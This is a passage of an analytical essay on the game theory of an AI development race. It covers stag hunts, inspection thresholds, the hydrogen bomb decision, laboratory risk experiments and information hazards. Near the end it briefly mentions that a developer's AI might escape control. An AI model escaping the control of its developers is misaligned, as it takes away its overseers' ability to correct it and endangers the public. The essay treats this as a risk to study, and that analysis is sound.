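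The post concludes that the heads of the leading labs should find an agreement feasible by their own estimates of the risk, but the evidence is thin. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, but Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". The risk of disaster above which an agreement becomes feasible also depends on how much each of them wants to win. If hope of a longer life led a leader to see disaster as only three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 25 percent.

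### Why the fear of losing still matters

L does not appear in the threshold, and the post correctly points out that the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear can still start the race. The researcher Katja Grace illustrated this in TIME in 2023 with a crowd on thin ice and riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint first, and less carefully.

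The model also shows how much confidence a side needs before it will hold back. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. It compares two gambles:

- Holding back is worth 0 with probability p, and the payoff for holding back alone with probability 1 − p.
- Racing is worth the payoff for racing alone with probability p, and the payoff for both racing with probability 1 − p.

If W and L are equal, holding back is the better gamble when p is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). The next table keeps W at 1 and D at 9, and adds a case in which L is three times W.

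| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if L = 1 | Confidence needed if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |

At the 10 percent threshold, a side would need to be certain that its rival will cooperate. A stag hunt just above the threshold is therefore not much easier to manage than a prisoner's dilemma, since both require very good inspection. At 25 percent, rough evidence may be enough.

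Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They call the contest between the United States and China a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state needs only 11 percent confidence that its rival will hold back to do the same. But in another example from the paper, the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it would have to be more than 90 percent confident in China's restraint to hold back. It is only 80 percent confident, so it builds. How good inspection has to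 be therefore depends heavily on how bad each side thinks defeat would be.

The model uses a single q, but the danger may depend on how many sides are racing. Suppose one racer creates a 15 percent danger and a second raises it to 20 percent. The confidence a side needs to hold back then falls from 63 to 44 percent, because joining the race now adds some risk. If the second racer added more than about 9 points, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was racing.

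However, a developer that cheats while its rival holds back has no close competitor, so it may take more care. The danger of building alone is therefore what matters for the threshold. Suppose a race between two sides carries a 15 percent chance of disaster, but a lone developer could reduce that to 8 percent. Building alone is then worth 0.2, and the sides are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that races are dangerous does not by itself show that an agreement would be stable.

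The two sides may also disagree about q. If one believes it is 15 percent and the other believes it is 5 percent, the first is in a stag hunt and the second is in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race, and so will the first if it knows what the second believes. Even if both believe q is 15 percent, they may still race if each suspects the other of believing it is 5 percent. Convincing a rival that one takes the danger seriously can therefore matter as much as allowing inspections.

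### The temptation to break out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in the early phase of superintelligence. A government alarmed enough to sign one would also see that it might never catch up if it fell a few months behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "breakout", meaning leaving or breaking an agreement to gain a decisive lead before others can respond, "is too easy".

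His two reasons are the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will. Once the danger passes the threshold, only the fear remains. If the race is tight and the loser never recovers, L is large, so each side needs a great deal of confidence in the other. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about assurance than as a claim that both governments would want to cheat.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the argument is self-defeating. An AI able to overwhelm every army on Earth would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would make its makers more likely to lose control of it. The assumption that makes the prize so large would then also increase the danger. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the larger the prize, the greater the danger must be to outweigh it.

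*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, one of them is certain to build AGI eventually. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

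A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in what the study calls a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain and loss are equal when c is 2. Despite its title, the study does not establish that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not estimate any of these quantities.

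Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. If both paces bring the same income until AGI arrives, the threat works when c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With a gain of 2 and a 10 percent chance per round, c only has to exceed 0.2, so restraint can hold even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

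The threat weakens as AGI gets closer. At a 50 percent chance of AGI per round, the cost must exceed 1. If AGI is certain to arrive in the round in which a country cheats, the cost must exceed 2 again, because there is no later round in which to punish the cheater. This is the situation Aschenbrenner fears. The model also favors agreements by assuming that a country that cheats for a round without reaching AGI keeps no lead from it.

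### When rivals can see and answer each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a lead does last. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, from zero to full speed, and each can see how capable the other's technology is. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady rate, slower than a firm's full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

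Two firms that race go at full speed forever. Two firms that pace advance together along the threshold and run no risk. Which of these can last depends on four quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.
- g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.
- λ is the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that sums up how dangerous racing from the threshold would be.

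Suppose a firm moving at full speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. This gives three cases.

1. **λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 percent a year.** Only racing is an equilibrium. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow 5 points a year faster, and the hazard is too small to cancel that. Both prefer the race, so they are in deadlock.
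2. **λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 5 to 10 percent a year.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. But a firm that slows down against a rival that never does gives up 10 points of its own growth, and is safer only until the rival catches up.
3. **λ is above (1 − g)α, or 10 percent a year.** Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is. The leader's technology sets the level of danger, so it can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

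The middle case resembles a stag hunt. In one illustration, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less, if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. With the same parameters, two evenly matched firms that both go slowly forever earn 0.40 each, 16 percent more than two that race. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that a leader may be able to test its rival's intentions at little cost.

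None of the three cases is a prisoner's dilemma. In these cases, a firm that breaks a pact never gets to race alone, because its rival sees the breach and responds at once. Cheating can only lead to a race between the two, so if both prefer pacing to racing, neither has a reason to cheat. But if firms can hide their progress for a time, cheating becomes tempting again. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is therefore about how far a cheater could get before the other side noticed and caught up.

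An agreement can also come too late. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader won't wait for safety to catch up, because it would give up too much growth while the danger continues. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed, the dividing lines in the example would fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 2 and 4 percent.

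Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, so in the first example even a 4 percent annual chance of a disaster that killed millions would leave the firms in deadlock. A government would then have to change the payoffs or impose a common rule.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon up to a thousand times more powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. None of the eight members present recommended such an effort.

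They disagreed about the terms of restraint. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. The six argued that the United States would lose little by holding back alone, because its large stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for reprisals if the Soviets built the weapon and used it.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors. Their proposal suited a stag hunt, because America would hold back if others did, and it could use instruments that detect tests to check that they were.

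President Truman's military advisers thought the United States would be much worse off if it alone held back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from building one. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two later presidents, described the final meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. It took place in January 1950 and lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice".

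A side that expects its rival to race will race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so the answer to Truman's question would not show which game it was. The two games differ in whether the United States would still have wanted the bomb if it had been confident that the Soviets were holding back. In its memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission had framed the issue as whether America should now develop the weapon. According to Bundy, nobody presented the president with a plan based on the Fermi-Rabi proposal.

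In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York argued that the United States could have held back from developing the hydrogen bomb without much danger, even if the Soviet Union had not. America would still have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb it tested in November 1952. The first Soviet device with a thermonuclear component, tested in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons. That test would have set off an American crash program, which York thought would have produced a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested theirs in November 1955, as they actually did. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a stockpile takes years.

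York thought the Soviets would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would have had no American tests to spur them on. The Soviet record partly supports him. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a committee in Moscow took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement, and the government ordered its development on 26 February 1950. After an enormous American test in March 1954, Soviet scientists became convinced that an effective design existed and found it by the end of April. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) adds that fallout from the American tests gave other countries essential information.

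But the Soviet Union had not waited for Truman. In June 1948 a group including the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Sakharov, whose ideas became the basis of the first Soviet designs, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had "no doubts about the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon". *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that he also dismissed the Fermi-Rabi idea of an agreement.

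Sakharov's opinion carries weight because he worked inside the Soviet program, but he was a young physicist in 1950 and did not make Stalin's decisions. His reasons also leave the question open. According to Physics Today, he justified his work as his American counterparts did, by the danger that the other country would have a monopoly. A pledge that both sides could check would have reduced that danger. But the Soviets were far behind in atomic bombs and may have wanted a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, in which case no assurance would have stopped them.

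York's comparison has its own weakness. Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* points out that American officials in the 1950s had political reasons to dismiss the 1953 Soviet device as less than a hydrogen bomb. But York's argument requires only that America could have responded in time, which its large stock of atomic bombs makes plausible. He put the chance that restraint would head off the weapon at well below even, but argued that so great a benefit justified a small risk.

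Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it ignored politics. A president who had held back alone and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, so losing the race was worse for Truman than for the country. Bundy concluded that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but should have had a third, a ban on thermonuclear tests. Neither side could be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and the instruments that had detected the Soviet atomic bomb could have detected a test that broke the ban. By York's timeline, the United States would then have had time to respond.

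Such a ban had to come before the first hydrogen bomb test. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during World War II, privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to act in time. By then Acheson would not try to stop the program, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb that November. Neither government had asked the other whether there was an alternative, though Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban.

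## Judging whether a greater danger makes people hold back

In theory, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable, because neither side gains by racing alone. In practice, people also have to trust each other, and they may not see why their own small step matters. Researchers have studied both problems in laboratory games where participants can lose real money.

### A loss that everyone shares

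Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) set up 30 groups of six students for their study *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each student had €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, the students took home whatever they had left. If the pot fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group.

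| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected savings of a student who gave nothing in a group that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 10 percent risk, the groups had good reason not to pursue the target, and at 50 percent, success was worth no more than giving nothing. At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as giving nothing, but half the groups still narrowly missed the target.

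*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer version with 286 people in Spain. Every day for 28 days, participants joined a new group of six, received 100 points each and decided how many to give up. A group was safe if its members gave up at least 300 points in total. Groups reached this target 48 percent of the time when the chance of loss was 60 percent, and 75 percent when it was 90 percent.

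Participants also stated how much they would give if they knew what the rest of their group did and believed. They offered 34 points on average if most of the others gave less than a fair share and thought that was enough. They offered 44 points if most gave at least a fair share but thought less was enough, and 49 points if most gave less than a fair share but believed everyone ought to give one. Assurance about a rival's conduct therefore raised offers, and so did a shared view of what each side owed.

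In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024), Vriens, Szekely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 293 new participants in June 2020. Groups again succeeded more often when the danger was greater. When the risk of loss rose halfway through, the success rate rose from 62 to 81 percent, and when the risk fell, the rate dropped from 78 to 31 percent. Contributions dropped as soon as the risk fell, whereas in the first experiment they had declined slowly. An agreement that rivals reach while alarmed may therefore not last once the alarm fades.

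These games probably make restraint look easier than it is for developers. In a later experiment by Milinski's team, people cooperated less when the reward for reaching the goal was weeks away, and less still when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. An AI company likewise earns revenue well before the disaster it risks, which may be years off.

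### A danger point that nobody can locate

Everyone in those games knew exactly how much was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

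When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the other 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. Sixteen of these groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it.

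The prices explain the difference.

1. **The threshold is 150, and nine members buy 15 chips each.** The tenth member must also buy 15. Leaving out one expensive chip would save €0.95 (its price minus the €0.05 it pays back) but cost that member €15. Nobody wants to cheat.
2. **The threshold is 150, and the others buy nothing.** One member can buy only 20 chips, which cannot save the group, so that member buys nothing either. As in a stag hunt, there are two equilibria, and the members have to coordinate on the better one. Pledges help them do it.
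3. **The threshold is somewhere from 100 to 200, and all ten members plan to buy 20 chips each.** Leaving out one expensive chip still saves €0.95. But it raises the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which costs that member €0.15. The other nine bear nine-tenths of the added risk, which is a hazard externality. The member leaves out the chip.
4. **Everyone reasons this way about every expensive chip.** The total sinks to 100, where the loss is certain and one chip fewer cannot make it any likelier. Even a cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer, so members who care only about their own money buy none.

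Barrett says that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the threshold puts the students back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the possible disaster is just as bad.

When only the threshold was uncertain, 36 percent of the students still bought exactly the ten cheap chips, and 30 percent bought none. Faced with an uncertain danger, many took cheap precautions but not the expensive ones that would have made the group safe. The White House accord of 2026 fits that pattern, since the companies accepted audits but no limit on speed, though other explanations are possible.

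Uncertainty also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five contributed less. Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher totals for the group, about 166 chips on average against 150, but bought only about half as many. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one student gave much less than promised.

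Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how narrow the range of possible tipping points must be for cooperation to succeed. Withholding an expensive chip always saves a member €0.95, but it adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range. The two amounts are equal at a width of 15.8 chips, so in theory cooperation should succeed if the range is narrower than that and fail if it is wider.

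| Possible thresholds | Cost to a member of leaving out one expensive chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups. In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The sharp change between the second and third rows is the most informative result, because their ranges differ by only ten chips.

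The same formula shows that a greater danger can make people hold back even when the threshold is uncertain. If the loss were more than €95 instead of €15, withholding a chip would not pay even with a range of 100 to 200. A developer who expected to die, not just lose their shares, might therefore hold back even if the threshold were very uncertain. Nobody tested the students with losses that large.

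Talking seems to help in this kind of game. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although determined free riders ignored these messages. Communication may be one reason Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did so well with a known threshold, while half of Milinski's failed at 90 percent risk. Another difference is that Barrett and Dannenberg's groups were certain to suffer the loss if they fell short.

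### A race with a prize

Nobody in the threshold games could win anything by getting ahead of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In their experiment, 340 people recruited online completed a race in which each played the role of a company competing with one rival.

In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen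 Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with the higher maximum. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, also didn't predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

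When the maximum risk was 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That comparison is weaker evidence because Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and because 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the version with a 60 percent maximum. Once the analysis adjusted for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

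The payoffs help to explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race (the average length under the rules) against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, and the chance of a setback is only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90 percent. The expected payoff from choosing Unsafe once is about 99 units with that maximum and about 103 with a maximum of 60 percent, both far more than the 59 units from always playing Safe.

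The setback also affected only a player who won or tied. A player who lost kept the earnings from every round, however recklessly they had played. If both players always chose Unsafe in a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, each could expect about 7 units. Either could have earned 16.6 units by choosing Safe once and losing on purpose. Losing would not protect a player if a rival's disaster destroyed everyone. The experiment therefore tests how competition affects people's choices much more than how the risk of a shared loss does.

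Szekely and colleagues tested the same two risk levels, 60 and 90 percent, in a game with a shared loss and no prize, and the higher risk made a large difference. The contrast suggests that a prize can outweigh fear, but the two games also differed in group size, length and how the loss worked. None of these experiments combined a prize for speed with a disaster that ruined everyone, as a risky race does.

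Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players may therefore have been responding to their rival's last move or to how reckless the race was overall.

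The evidence that falling behind makes players more reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that result was only just significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead did not reduce the odds. A designer could reasonably plan for rivals to copy each other's carelessness, but has less reason to expect that the one behind will always be more reckless.

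In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI language models through the same race. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 to 83 percent. Before interpreting such choices as strategy, the researchers tested whether a small model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. A simulated race between language models is therefore poor evidence of how rival companies would behave, even when the models' average choices resemble those of humans.

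### Asking where the danger point lies

Anyone judging a proposed agreement should ask whether the rivals know and agree on where the danger begins, and whether they can tell whose step would cross that point. If each rival can believe that the danger begins further on, evidence that a disaster would be terrible may do little to make them hold back.

Nobody has located the threshold at which AI development would become catastrophic. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe can believe that the next one will be safe too, and each small advance adds only a little to the risk. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about the climate threshold to near zero, and the uncertainty about AI may be no easier to reduce.

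Better tests for dangerous abilities could narrow the range, but narrowing it only partly may achieve nothing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would still have left it three times too wide. They also note that early warnings can be false or come too late to act on.

Rivals must also place the danger in roughly the same range. The students all saw the same neutral wheel, but a company with a finished model to sell has a reason to believe that the danger starts with the next model. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because a political one would not have been credible. Even so, the cuts that countries pledged under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 were almost certain to be too small to meet its 2 degree Celsius limit on warming.

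Finally, each side has to know what holding back requires of it. With a threshold of 150 chips and ten members, a fair share was obviously 15, and more than half the students bought exactly that. If the danger in AI comes from the single most capable system, the leader is the one who has to hold back its next model, but if the danger builds up across every company's systems, each company can say that the others should hold back instead.

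Where the rivals cannot agree on the danger point, they can set their own limit, well short of where any of them expects trouble. This limit can be as exact as the 150 chips, but crossing it carries no natural penalty. The rivals would have to impose one, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

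## Finding out whether the rival is racing

A developer that expects its rival to race will usually race too. If it is wrong, it takes on the risks of a race unnecessarily. The United States overestimated a rival in the 1940s, when it believed Germany might be close to an atomic bomb, and again in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

### The German bomb

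Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, a strong chemical industry and an army that was already organizing uranium research.

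In 1942, however, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. A small group of physicists kept trying to build a reactor. The Allies did not know that their rival had dropped out of the race, and in the same year the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, grew from laboratory research into an industry that would employ more than 100,000 people.

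The Allies learned how far Germany was from a bomb through the Alsos mission, an American unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the armies across Europe. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Some officials in Washington suspected that the papers had been planted, but the mission removed most remaining doubt in April 1945, when it found an unfinished reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The German physicists had misjudged the race too. They had assumed that they were ahead, and when they heard about Hiroshima in British captivity, several at first refused to believe it.

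The mistake affected safety as well as speed. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) report in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Edward Teller worried a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. They think the project put development first partly because of uncertainty about German progress.

### Motives that outlast the rival

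Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Near the end of 1944, he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the Allied project for reasons of conscience.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat described why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work. Another physicist, Robert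 Wilson, said decades later that people had not been thinking about leaving when Germany surrendered, and that he could not understand why he had not left then.

Officials had a political reason to continue the project, since stopping would have looked much like failure. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring a relentless investigation.

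The bomb had also acquired new purposes before the original one disappeared. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that they might use it against Japan. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had said at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades later, so the wording may be unreliable.

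Continuing may have been justified, since the war with Japan was still going on. But good intelligence about Germany barely changed the project's plans, though it did change one physicist's. Anyone hoping to end a race by showing that the rival has stopped should first ask the people running the remaining program whether they would stop too. If they would carry on for revenue, prestige or scientific interest, intelligence about the rival will not slow them down.

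### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have up to ten ICBMs by mid-1959, 100 about a year later and 500 a year or two after that. The United States had no ICBM in service, and the expected shortfall became known as the missile gap.

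Analysts had little evidence of what Soviet industry was building, so their figures described what it could build if it tried. When President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, he had also relied on what the Soviets could do.

Many people gained from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give larger numbers than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Missile manufacturers stood to win contracts. Democrats used the supposed missile gap against a Republican administration, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Looking strong was cheaper than building missiles, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages.

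President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding missiles deployed in large numbers, but he could not publish that without admitting to the flights. The photographs also covered only part of the country, so they did not settle the matter. Suppose a rival has 20 launch sites scattered at random. A search of a tenth of its territory has a 12 percent chance of missing all of them. If the search covers half the territory, the chance falls to about one in a million, so finding nothing would be strong evidence that the rival does not have that many sites.

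Satellites provided that coverage. The first successful mission of the Corona program, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably lower. The United States by then had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger bomber force than the Soviet Union.

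Kennedy's officials doubted the missile gap within weeks of taking office, but his administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, an American official exposed Khrushchev's bluff in a speech, and the next year Khrushchev began sending missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives, but many think the exposed weakness was one of them. The satellites corrected Washington's false fear, but may also have given Moscow reason to be afraid.

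### What happens when rivals learn where they stand

Emery and colleagues built a model of this problem from the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each team's score is its capability minus its safety. They considered two developers and three states of knowledge:

- **Unknown:** Neither side knows anyone's capability, including its own.
- **Private:** Each side knows its own capability but not its rival's.
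- **Public:** Both sides know both capabilities.

The older model's finding that more information can make a race more dangerous depends on its assumption that even a tiny lead always wins. Emery and colleagues think real technology races involve more luck. In their model, a lead only improves a side's chance of winning, and how much it helps depends on m, the decisiveness of the race.

The usual formula of this type gives a side whose score is ahead by d a winning chance of 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where a higher m means a more decisive race. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52 percent when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and nearly 100 percent when m is 100. A side gains more by cutting safety a little when m is higher, which is why more decisive races are more dangerous under most of the conditions Emery and colleagues examined.

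A simplified case shows both effects of public knowledge. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, and each side considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the sides know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, and the chance when one side is known to be more capable.

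| What both sides know | m = 4 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| They are level | 50% | 90% |
| One leads by 0.5 | 40% | 59% |
| One leads by 1 | 15% | 14% |

Learning that the race is close makes it more dangerous, because a small cut in safety may decide who wins. The race becomes safer if the rivals learn that one is far ahead, mainly because the leader can be careful and still expect to win. With a lead of 1 and m at 4, the leader takes full precautions, while the laggard runs a 68 percent risk but wins only about a fifth of the time.

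Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, and is often better when the race is moderately decisive. A side that doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is keeps taking risks even when cutting corners gains it little, while sides that know they are far apart invest more in safety.

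Other work that Emery and colleagues review fits the two historical cases. A side that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, which raises the risk. A laggard that doesn't know it is behind tries harder than one that does, and one that discovers it is far behind may give up. Khrushchev did not give up, but each side in the model chooses only once, so a laggard can't look for another way to catch up. Laboratory races provide only weak evidence on whether falling behind makes people reckless.

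Emery and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness contributes to the disaster, as it could if either side's AI might escape control. The more it contributes, the greater the danger, because losers tend to be the side that was behind, which cuts more corners, and because each side has an incentive to leave safety to the other.

Publishing capabilities is therefore risky when rivals are nearly level and both think a few months' lead would be decisive. Sharing evidence about intentions or safety practices is less likely to do harm, because it doesn't show either side how close it is to winning.

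### Is China racing?

Many people in Washington describe the United States and China as racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it is far from clear that both countries are in such a race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

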